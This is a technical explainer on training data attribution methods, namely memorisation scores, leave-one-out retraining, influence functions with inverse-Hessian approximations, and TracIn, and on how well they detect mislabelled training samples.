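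An error of 0.035 hardly matters for a score that can approach 1, but average held-out influence is far smaller. The test accuracy of the CIFAR-100 models varied by about 0.3 percentage points from one model to the next. Comparing the average accuracy of 2,800 models with that of 1,200 gives a standard error of about 0.01 points, or one test image in 10,000. When Feldman and Zhang removed about a thousand of the training images they had found most helpful, the loss in accuracy suggests that even these images had each contributed only about a quarter of a correctly classified test image. Retraining thousands of networks can therefore be enough to measure how strongly a model memorises a label, but not to show whether that label helps or harms held-out accuracy overall.

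The second probability in the memorisation score is the accuracy counterpart of leave-one-out loss. Feldman and Zhang note that Jiang and colleagues use it on its own to measure how regular a sample is. When the network fits nearly all its training labels, the first probability is close to 1, so the second probability and the full score rank samples in almost the same order. When the network fails to fit a wrong label, the second probability is the better signal, just as leave-one-out loss is better than self-influence.

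### How the subset score differs from leaving one sample out

The estimator measures the effect of adding a sample to a random 70% of the data, whereas true leave-one-out removes it from the full dataset. The difference matters most for samples with only a few similar samples in the dataset. Suppose a mislabelled photograph has one duplicate with the same wrong label, and the network reproduces that label whenever it has trained on either copy. Leaving out one copy changes nothing, so the true memorisation score is 0. In the subset procedure, the duplicate is also missing from the training data of about 30% of the models trained without the photograph, so the estimated score is about 0.3. A correctly labelled but unusual photograph with only one similar photograph in the dataset also scores about 0.3, for the same reason.

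Training on larger subsets comes closer to true leave-one-out, but fewer of the models are then trained without any given sample. For an error of 0.1, the bound requires about 11,000 runs at 99% of the data, compared with 480 at 70%. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a rough balance.

They also remark that for subsets of half the data, their score is closely related to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what each player contributes to a joint result. Here the players are training samples, and the result is the model's accuracy on a chosen sample. The definitions in Wang and Jia show that the match is better with another measure, the Banzhaf value. Let $U(S)$ be the accuracy after training on a subset $S$. The Banzhaf value averages the gain from adding sample $i$ over all subsets of the other samples, with equal weight:

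$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

Nearly all subsets of a large dataset contain close to half of it. With 50,000 samples, the typical deviation from 25,000 is about 112, so the average over all subsets is almost the same as the average over half-size subsets. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to each subset size. All the subsets of ten samples together count as much as all the subsets of 25,000, and a model trained on ten photographs behaves very differently from one trained on half the data.

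Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value much as Feldman and Zhang estimate memorisation. Both compare models trained with a sample to models trained without it, but Wang and Jia measure accuracy on held-out data. For the 20 photographs whose leave-one-out rankings had a correlation of 0.001 between seeds, the Banzhaf rankings had a correlation of 0.856. The gain in finding wrong labels was smaller, and the score was still a weak guide to them. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the samples it flagged were mislabelled, compared with 9% for leave-one-out and 10% for chance.

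### Retraining only part of the network

Feldman and Zhang also tried a much faster version. They trained ResNet50 once on all of CIFAR-100 and kept the output of its second-to-last layer as a fixed description of each photograph. For each random subset, they then trained only a new final layer on these descriptions, which was 720 times as fast as training the whole network.

Retraining only the final layer did not work as a shortcut. It gave just 38 photographs memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 of the 50,000 under full retraining. The final layer had more than 200,000 parameters, enough to memorise labels. But the network had first been trained on all the data, so it already produced similar descriptions for a mislabelled photograph and for photographs that really belonged to the recorded class. A new final layer could then predict the wrong label without being trained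 on that photograph. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The retrained final layers reached 75.8% on test data, almost the same as the 75.9% of the network trained on everything, while networks trained from scratch on 70% of the data reached 72.3%.

Memorisation of wrong labels seems to be spread across layers rather than concentrated just before the final one. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reset one layer of a trained network at a time and retrained it on only the correctly labelled samples, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the mislabelled samples their wrong labels nearly 100% of the time. No single one of those layers was needed to remember the wrong labels, so retraining any one of them would not have removed a sample's influence. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) found that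 in language models fine-tuned on 12 classification tasks, the layers together shift mislabelled samples gradually towards the wrong class, and that deeper layers matter more on tasks where the model generalises better.

A retraining shortcut is therefore safe only if the parts it keeps fixed never learned from the labels being tested. For example, a final layer can be retrained on features from a network that was trained on other data. The resulting leave-one-out scores are genuine, but they apply to this simpler model.

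Another shortcut is to keep the whole trained network and continue training it for a while without the sample. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites a warning that the resulting change may come from the additional training rather than the missing sample, especially if the network had not fully converged.

### When an average cannot put samples in order

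Training is random, so it produces one distribution of outcomes with a sample and another without it. Averaging over runs compares only the means of these distributions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) gives an example from a small regression problem. Removing one training point changed the average prediction the most. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, and this second point was the most influential by a measure that compares entire distributions.

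*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) shows why this prevents a complete ranking, since which sample is more harmful can depend on what the user plans to do. Suppose that removing sample A always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing sample B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Either removal raises accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Someone who will retrain once should remove A, because removing B will probably make no difference, but someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model should remove B.

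Panda and colleagues replace the average with a hypothesis test. An observer sees a result from one training run, such as the loss on a test sample, and must decide whether the run included a particular training sample. If the sample was present, the observer wrongly decides that it was missing with probability $\alpha$. If it was missing, the observer wrongly decides that it was present with probability $\beta$. The easier it is to keep both probabilities low, the more influential the sample. Making the decision rule stricter or looser lowers one probability and raises the other, so each sample has a curve of possible pairs $(\alpha,\beta)$. The curves of two samples can cross, in which case neither sample is more influential at every value of $\alpha$.

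The method gets back to a single number through a result similar to the central limit theorem. Training consists of many small steps, and under certain conditions the curve for the whole process approaches the one for telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres lie $\mu$ apart. Then

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the observer can reach $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.20$, $\mu$ is about 2.5. If the observer can do no better than guess, $\mu$ is 0. Since $\mu$ is one number, it puts all samples in order.

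Measuring $\mu$ by retraining would take hundreds of runs with and without each sample. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, avoids this by using a single run in which the model trains on the full dataset throughout. After each pass through the data, f-INE compares the test sample's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the training sample and one that does not. The values collected over the run stand in for results from separate runs, so f-INE is in practice a gradient method, although its definition is based on retraining. f-INE then tries many decision thresholds and keeps the $\mu$ with the largest magnitude, which can exaggerate chance differences.

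f-INE's advantage on wrong labels is mainly stability. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of MNIST, trained a small network and ranked the samples by self-influence. f-INE found wrong labels about as well as TracIn, the gradient-based method of Pruthi and colleagues, with a difference of 0.05%. It beat influence functions by 3.8% on average and TRAK, which combines compressed gradients from several models, by 13.9%. On CIFAR-10 it again roughly equalled TracIn, beat influence functions by 14.0% and TRAK by 10.2%, and had the least variation over three training runs. TracIn adds up gradient products over checkpoints, so the tie suggests that the shape of the distribution adds little when the labels are wrong at random. A random error tends to have a large effect on its own loss in every run, so an average can detect it.

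### When retraining is affordable

Retraining is easiest for models whose training loss has a single minimum, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Every run that converges on the same data reaches the same parameters, so a single run without a sample gives the exact effect of removing it. Each run can start from the parameters fitted to the full dataset and finish in a few steps, because the starting point doesn't affect the result.

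*LoRIF* (2026) describes a leave-one-out experiment on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for three passes over 1,024 short texts. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the texts and 50 more that each left out one chosen text, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed had the same starting parameters and the same batches, except for the missing text. Much of the seed's effect therefore cancels when the losses are subtracted, so the experiment needs fewer seeds than it would with unrelated runs. Leaving out each of the 1,024 texts in turn would have taken 51,250 runs.

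Whether to leave out single samples or train on random subsets depends mostly on how many labels are in question. If a fine-tuning run takes five minutes, 480 runs on random 70% subsets take 40 hours and score every sample in the dataset. Testing 50 suspect labels individually with 20 shared seeds takes 1,020 runs, more than twice as long. Testing ten labels this way takes 220 runs, and the results apply to the full training set.

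## Estimating the scores from gradients

Gradient methods estimate both scores from a single training run. An influence function uses the trained model's gradients and curvature to predict the effect of retraining without a sample. TracIn (Pruthi et al.) adds up how much each sample lowered the loss on a given example during training.

### Deriving the influence function

The derivation in Koh and Liang starts by changing the weight of one training sample. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss, including any penalty on large parameters, and give sample $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

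$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\big\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_i,\theta)\big\}.$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is the ordinary fit $\hat\theta$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the sample's own term in the average, which is the same as leaving the sample out.

At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$. Let $\delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ be the change in the parameters, $g_i$ the gradient of the sample's loss at $\hat\theta$, and $H_i$ the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. If $\delta$ is small, a first-order expansion around $\hat\theta$ gives

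$$0\approx\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon g_i+(H+\epsilon H_i)\,\delta.$$

The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. The change $\delta$ is itself roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon H_i\delta$ is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, and the derivation drops it. This leaves $\delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}g_i$, and setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}g_i.$$

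By the chain rule, a change $\delta$ in the parameters changes the loss at another sample $z$ by about $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient at $z$. The estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore

$$\Delta(z_i,z)\approx\frac1n\,g^\top H^{-1}g_i,$$

the formula used earlier for the five bearings. Dropping $\epsilon H_i\delta$ caused part of the error in that example. Both $H$ and $H_i$ are 1 there, and keeping the term divides the predicted move by $1-1/5$, which turns 0.16 into the correct 0.2.

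The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum. If training stopped early, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is not zero, and the formula omits a term in the expansion for the change in the parameters that further training would have made.

The loss must also have a second derivative. Support vector machines, a type of classifier, use the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian contains no information about how close a sample is to the kink. Koh and Liang found that the influence function considerably overestimated the effects of removing samples from such a model. When they kept the fitted parameters but calculated the influence with a smooth approximation of the hinge, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

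Finally, the curvature must be positive in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, many parameter settings fit equally well and $H$ has no inverse. If the loss curves downwards in any direction, the model is not at a minimum. Large neural networks usually violate this assumption.

### What the inverse Hessian costs

Forming the Hessian for $n$ samples and $p$ parameters takes about $np^2$ operations, and inverting it takes about $p^3$. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and the inversion takes about $10^{18}$ operations.

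The formula requires only the product $H^{-1}v$ for a given vector $v$, not the whole inverse. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Software can calculate $Hv$ for one sample without forming $H$, in about the time it takes to calculate one gradient. Koh and Liang describe two ways to calculate $H^{-1}v$ from these Hessian-vector products.

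The method of conjugate gradients searches for the vector $t$ that minimises $\tfrac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t$, which is $t=H^{-1}v$. Each step goes through the whole dataset and takes about $np$ operations. An exact answer takes $p$ steps, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out that the method requires positive curvature, which deep networks lack; with negative curvature, the expression has no minimum.

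The other method is a stochastic series known as LiSSA. It starts from $s_0=v$ and repeats

$$s_j=v+(I-H)\,s_{j-1},$$

replacing $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one random sample or a small batch. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $v=1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. Users first scale the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1, because the series can otherwise diverge. Directions with little curvature then converge slowly. At a curvature of 0.001, the series needs about 4,600 steps to come within 1% of the answer.

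LiSSA's result depends on the scaling, the batch size and the number of steps. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) show how to choose them from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (the loss's greatest curvature in any direction) and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). They found that LiSSA converges only if the batch is large enough, but the required size was modest for all the models they tested.

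### Why self-influence costs more

Held-out influence needs only one of these calculations. The average of the held-out gradients is a single vector $\bar g$, so a user can compute $s=H^{-1}\bar g$ once and then score every training sample with $s^\top g_i/n$. Self-influence is $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i/n$, so the user must compute $H^{-1}g_i$ separately for each of the $n$ training samples.

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They ran LiSSA for 5,000 steps with one image per step and averaged ten repeats, so one inverse product took 50,000 Hessian-vector products. One inverse product is enough to compute held-out influence for the whole training set. Self-influence needs one for each training image, which would take 2.75 billion Hessian-vector products at the same precision. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision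 via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022) calls it "intolerable" to run LiSSA for every sample of a real dataset.

For a model this small, inverting the Hessian directly would be quicker. The inversion takes about 4 trillion operations, and multiplying the result by all 55,000 gradients takes another 3.4 trillion, while 2.75 billion Hessian-vector products take at least 22 trillion. Computing the inverse takes many operations, but once stored, it can be reused for every sample. Most practical methods for computing self-influence therefore use an approximate inverse that is small enough to store.

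### Damping and what it changes

Damping replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. To see its effect, consider the Hessian's eigenvectors $u_k$, perpendicular directions that each have their own curvature $\lambda_k$. Along these directions the damped estimate splits into separate terms:

$$g^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i=\sum_k\frac{(g\cdot u_k)(g_i\cdot u_k)}{\lambda_k+\lambda}.$$

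Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Sample A's gradient is 1 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one, while sample B's is 2 and 0. The table gives their self-influence under several approximations, without the common factor $1/n$.

| Calculation | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 25.1 | 0.40 |
| Damping of 0.1 | 2.37 | 0.40 |
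| Damping of 1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Steep direction only | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| No Hessian | 1.25 | 4.00 |

With the exact inverse, A scores far higher because its gradient points in a direction where the loss on the other samples has little curvature. Damping adds artificial curvature in that direction. Damping of 0.1 removes most of A's score, and damping of 1 reverses the order.

Koh and Liang used a damping of 0.01 for a network that had not converged. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) sets the damping separately for each layer, at one tenth of the layer's average curvature. This can exceed the curvature in most directions. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, cite findings that most of a network's eigenvalues lie near zero and a few are much larger. If 1% of the directions have a curvature of 100 and the rest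 have almost none, the average is about 1, and a damping of 0.1 exceeds the curvature in 99% of directions. In those directions, the estimate treats the other samples' resistance as the same.

Damping makes the curvature positive in every direction only if $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature. If a direction has a curvature of −0.05, a damping of 0.01 leaves −0.04, and a sample with a gradient in that direction can receive a negative self-influence. To avoid this, Zhu and Cangelosi recommend the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature for the usual losses, but it discards the curvature of the network itself.

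### Approximate inverses small enough to store

The simplest shortcut is to compute influence for only some of the layers, most often the final one. A final layer with 512 inputs and ten classes has 5,130 parameters, so its Hessian is easy to invert. Pruthi and colleagues did this when they applied influence functions to CIFAR-10, treating the lower layers as fixed. The method ignores any effect that a label has through those layers, which is also why retraining only the final layer missed nearly all memorised samples.

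Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, keep all the layers but only some directions. Their method, Arnoldi iteration, multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian again and again, each time removing whatever overlaps with the vectors it already has. The result is a small matrix that describes the curvature within the space of those vectors. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) gives typical sizes of 200 vectors, from which the method keeps about 50 directions with the largest curvature. A user projects each sample's gradient onto these directions and divides by their eigenvalues, so the self-influence becomes

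$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{50}\frac{(g_i\cdot u_k)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The directions need to be found only once, on a subset of the data. The pseudocode in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) stores them for later calls. Schioppa and colleagues report that the method is 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as LiSSA, and applied it to models with several hundred million parameters.

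Arnoldi iteration discards the directions of low curvature, where the exact formula gives a sample the most influence. In the table above, it corresponds to "steep direction only", which puts B ahead of A. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it curious that keeping the low-curvature directions, which dominate the inverse, worked worse in practice. One plausible reason is that estimates of curvatures close to zero are unreliable, and dividing by them magnifies the errors. Keeping the steep directions avoids that problem but loses much of the information about how easily a sample can move the model.

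Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, uses the structure of each layer instead. In a fully connected layer, a sample's gradient is the product of two shorter vectors: the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $d$ of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. K-FAC approximates the layer's curvature by combining two small matrices, $A$, the average of $aa^\top$, and $Y$, the average of $dd^\top$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the user inverts two matrices with a million entries each instead of one with $10^{12}$. Without damping, the layer's contribution to self-influence also splits into two factors:

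$$\frac1n\,(a_i^\top A^{-1}a_i)(d_i^\top Y^{-1}d_i).$$

The first factor is large when the layer's inputs are unusual, much like leverage in linear regression, and the second is large when the error is unusual. K-FAC leaves out interactions between layers and any tendency for particular inputs to occur with particular errors. EK-FAC refines it by keeping K-FAC's directions but correcting the curvatures along them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to language models with at least 810 million parameters.

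Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is significantly more accurate than LiSSA for large models, because LiSSA cuts off its series and adds random noise. But their error analysis assumes that EK-FAC's directions exactly match those of the true matrix. If the directions are wrong, the error may be larger, and taking more steps does not reduce it as it does for LiSSA.

*DataInf* (2023) presents a method for low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps a large model's original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, this means 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. DataInf approximates the Hessian by the average of $g_jg_j^\top$ over the training samples, and then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

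$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_j g_jg_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_j\Big(I-\frac{g_jg_j^\top}{\lambda+\|g_j\|^2}\Big).$$

The right-hand side requires only products between gradients, so computing held-out influence takes a number of operations proportional to $np$. Self-influence still takes more, because each sample's score requires the products of its gradient with all the other samples' gradients.

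The swap can change the result considerably. If a model has one parameter, two samples with squared gradients of 0 and 2, and a damping of 0.1, the correct inverse is $1/1.1\approx0.91$, while DataInf gives about 5.2. In larger models, the term subtracted for each sample totals less than 1 over all directions, and so does the average of these terms. With thousands of directions, most therefore keep almost the full factor $1/\lambda$, as if there were no Hessian. Only directions that many samples' gradients share receive a noticeable correction. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri add that DataInf's error grows with the square of the model's size, which is why it is mainly used for low-rank fine-tuning.

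Their own method compresses the gradients by choosing $r$ parameters at random and keeping only those entries of every gradient. It then calculates influence as if the model had no other parameters. They call this dropout, after a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In most of their experiments, $r$ was between 16 and 128. Other methods compress gradients with a large random matrix, which takes much longer. For GPT-2, a language model, compressing all the gradients took 454 seconds with a fast version of the random matrix method and 10 seconds with dropout.

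Dropout also greatly reduces storage. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri applied it to a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and 10,700 training texts. At two bytes per number, the full gradients would take up about 148 terabytes, while keeping 128 entries per text takes less than 3 megabytes. The user must still compute every full gradient before discarding most of it, which Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri identify as the remaining bottleneck.

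They also prove a bound on the error in the inverse and describe it as a worst-case stability guarantee. The bound is at least $2/\lambda$, but the damped inverse is never larger than $1/\lambda$. A method that gave every sample a score of zero would therefore have a smaller worst-case error, so the support for dropout comes from experiments. With only two entries, dropout's results varied more between random choices than those of a random projection. With eight or more, the two methods were about equally stable.

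The next table gives approximate numbers of operations, leaving out the sample gradients that every method needs.

| Method | Preparation | Each self-influence score | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | $np^2+p^3$ | $p^2$ | Nothing |
| LiSSA | None | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products | Later terms of the series |
| Final layer with $q$ parameters | $nq^2+q^3$ | $q^2$ | Effects through other layers |
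| Arnoldi with $k$ directions | About 200 Hessian-vector products on a data subset | $kp$ | Directions of low curvature |
| K-FAC, layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs | $n(a^2+b^2)+a^3+b^3$ | $ab(a+b)$ | Links between layers, and between inputs and errors |
| DataInf | $np$ | $np$ | Most of the overlap between samples' gradients |
| Dropout to $r$ entries | $nr^2+r^3$ | $r^2$ | All other gradient entries |

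### Adding up the training steps with TracIn

TracIn needs neither a minimum nor a Hessian. Suppose that training uses one sample at a time. At step $t$ it uses sample $z_t$ and moves the parameters against that sample's gradient, with a step size $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t).$$

For a small step, the resulting fall in the loss at another sample $z$ is about

$$L(z,\theta_t)-L(z,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t).$$

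If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. TracIn's score for a training sample $z_i$ is the sum of these terms over all the steps that used the sample. A positive score means that training on the sample lowered the loss at $z$, so the score has the same sign as the leave-one-out effect. If training uses batches of $b$ samples, each sample in a batch gets its own term, divided by $b$.

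Without the small-step approximation, the scores of all training samples for a given $z$ would add up exactly to the fall in the loss on $z$ over training. Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual loss changes at each step.

Few people store the parameters after every step, but many save checkpoints at regular intervals. The practical version of TracIn assumes that training used each sample once between one checkpoint and the next, and evaluates the gradients at the checkpoints:

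$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z)=\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

For self-influence, the two gradients are the same, so the score is a sum of squared gradient lengths:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z_i)=\sum_k\eta_k\,\|\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k)\|^2.$$

This score requires one gradient per sample and checkpoint. Like exact self-influence, it is never negative, but it doesn't measure how strongly the other samples constrain the fit. They affect it only through the parameters at each checkpoint. In linear regression, the score at one checkpoint is proportional to $e_i^2\|x_i\|^2$, whereas the influence function gives a score proportional to $e_i^2h_i$. A sample with inputs twice as large as another's and the same residual therefore has a gradient-based score four times as high, even if a thousand similar samples constrain its prediction.

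For a fully connected layer, the squared length of the gradient for sample $i$ is $\|a_i\|^2\|d_i\|^2$, where $a_i$ is the layer's input and $d_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. In the final layer of a classifier, $d_i$ is the predicted probabilities minus the recorded label, written as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. A score from this layer therefore measures the size of the prediction error multiplied by the size of the features. The dot product of the gradients for samples $i$ and $j$ is $(a_i\cdot a_j)(d_i\cdot d_j)$. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 classes, computing it this way takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of 2 million.

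TracIn also differs from leave-one-out in how it treats duplicates. If two identical photographs have the same wrong label, leaving one out may change nothing, but TracIn gives both a high score because both contributed during training. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and for finding wrong labels it is, since a person would want to check both copies. But it means the score no longer estimates the effect of leaving out one sample.

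### Dropping the Hessian from held-out influence

*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, March 2026) argued for leaving the Hessian out of held-out influence as well, and for using only the final model. Its score sums the dot product of two gradients over the held-out samples $v_j$: $\sum_j\nabla L(v_j,\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$.

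The Hessian of a deep network may have no inverse, and damping it with a small $\lambda$ does not guarantee one. As $\lambda$ grows, the damped inverse approaches $I/\lambda$, which ranks samples the same way as using no Hessian. Values in between give an approximation whose error is hard to measure. The plain product of the gradients does not estimate the size of the leave-one-out effect, but Yang and colleagues believe that it reliably indicates the sign. A training sample whose gradient agrees with the held-out gradient resembles the held-out data, and in a well-trained network, more such samples tend to lower the held-out loss.

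The sign can still be wrong. A held-out gradient of $(1,\,0.1)$ and a training gradient of $(1,\,-0.1)$ have a dot product of $1-0.01=0.99$, so the sample looks helpful. With the Hessian, using the earlier curvatures of 10 and 0.01, the result is $1/10-0.01/0.01=-0.9$, so the sample is harmful. Dividing by the curvatures makes the small disagreement in the flat direction outweigh the large agreement in the steep one.

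Koh and Liang found the same problem in their model of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they removed the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the sign of the product depended only on whether the two labels matched. With the Hessian, many 7s were harmful. When the goal is to find wrong labels, summing the scores over held-out images of both digits can partly correct this problem. A 1 labeled "7" looks helpful for held-out 7s and harmful for held-out 1s. It shares more pixels with the 1s, so its total score is negative if the model's errors on the two digits are similar in size.

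Yang and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial datasets with some flipped labels. For a logistic regression model, the scores with and without the Hessian agreed almost perfectly. For a small neural network trained on 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled, the plain product separated wrong labels from correct ones, but the influence function did not. They attribute the difference to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian.

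They then used five image datasets with mistakes made by human annotators. When they removed the 5% of samples with the lowest scores and retrained, average accuracy was 82.3% for the plain product, 82.1% for LiSSA, 81.8% for DataInf and 81.3% for EK-FAC, compared with 80.9% without removal. The plain product's lead over LiSSA is no larger than the typical variation between runs. The results suggest that the approximate inverses added little on these datasets, but they don't show that removing the Hessian improves the scores.

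Dropping the Hessian also saves less time than it first appears to. On one of the datasets, the plain product took 0.03 seconds, LiSSA 7.7 and EK-FAC 22.5, but the gradients took another 65 seconds, which brings the totals to about 65, 73 and 88 seconds. Simplicity may be a better reason to drop the Hessian, since the plain product requires no choice of damping, scaling or number of steps.

Yang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when a network is far from convergence. The network's gradients are noisy at that stage, and the gradient on held-out data may not point towards parameters that would eventually work well.

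### Which checkpoints to use

The opposite problem occurs late in training, when the network has fitted the wrong labels and their gradients shrink towards zero. A ten-class network illustrates the effect of timing when examples are scored by the squared prediction error $\|d_i\|^2$ of its final layer. At the start, the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. Later, it gives the true class 0.9, whatever the recorded label, and splits the rest equally among the other classes. By the end, it gives each example's recorded label 0.99, whether or not it is correct.

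| Stage of training | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True classes learned | 0.011 | 1.79 |
| All labels memorised | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Only the middle checkpoint separates the two. An early checkpoint can even score the correct labels above the wrong one. If the bearing model starts training at 0.6, the squared gradient is 0.16 for the wrong label and 0.36 for each correct one. Once the model reaches 0.2, the squared gradient is 0.64 for the wrong label and 0.04 for each correct one.

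In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) found a similar pattern in influence on test images during training. They used 5,000 training images of two classes, either handwritten 7s and 9s or photographs of cars and planes, and flipped 40% of the labels. For very wide networks, theory gives a formula for the predictions at any time in training, so they could calculate which training images most influenced the prediction for each of 1,000 test images as training went on. At first, most of these influential images were correctly labelled. The share of mislabelled images then rose until they made up the majority, and fell again once the model had learned the wrong labels. The calculation applies to very wide two-layer networks, so the timing may differ in a deep one.

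Pruthi and colleagues give matching advice for TracIn. They recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss falls steadily, with more where it falls fastest. They advise against checkpoints from the unstable first steps or from after convergence, when tiny gradients mean they add little. In their experiment on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the full step-by-step TracIn scores than the last checkpoint did.

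They also found that different checkpoints reveal different errors. On CIFAR-10, they saved a checkpoint every 30 passes through the data, up to 270. The highest-scoring images at 30 passes included more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those at 150 included more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Weighting all the checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by step size.

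Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for held-out influence. When they averaged the plain product over checkpoints from all of training, accuracy after removal and retraining was 80.1%, compared with 80.9% for the network trained on all the data and 82.3% when they used the final model alone. They suggest that a sample can help at one stage and harm at another, so that its scores cancel. Scores cannot cancel in TracIn's self-influence, because every term is a square. Averaging over checkpoints is therefore less risky for self-influence than for held-out influence.

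The final model was also of some use for self-influence. Removing the samples with the highest squared gradients at the last checkpoint gave 82.5%, so its gradients still carried information about the labels. Before relying on a single checkpoint, a user can check the training loss. If it is close to zero for nearly every sample, the network has probably memorised the wrong labels too, and an earlier checkpoint is the better choice.

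## Checking whether the scores are accurate and repeatable

Estimated scores may differ from the change in loss that retraining without each sample would produce. They may also rank the samples differently when the same model is trained again. These problems need separate checks because scores can be repeatable without being accurate. Alphabetical order by file name, for instance, is the same after every run but has nothing to do with the effect of leaving a sample out.

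For both checks, researchers usually report the correlation between two lists of scores. A linear correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores in each list. Neither depends on scale, so estimates that are all ten times too small can still have a correlation of 1.

### Early comparisons with retraining

In 2017, Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. They used influence functions to predict how removing individual training images would change the loss on a test image, then removed those images one at a time and continued training from the fitted parameters. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, even though the network had not converged and its loss curved downwards in some directions.

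*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested whether this success extends to other networks. Its first experiments used the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The networks were small enough for the researchers to invert the exact Hessian, so no error could come from an approximate inverse. The researchers took the test flower with the highest loss, removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one by one, and continued training each time. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the estimated and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so the researchers had to add damping, and the correlation was 0.508. In a separate test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

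Rank correlations were lower for larger networks. The next table gives the correlations for the 40 most influential training images and the test image with the highest loss. All the networks used weight decay.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, about 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
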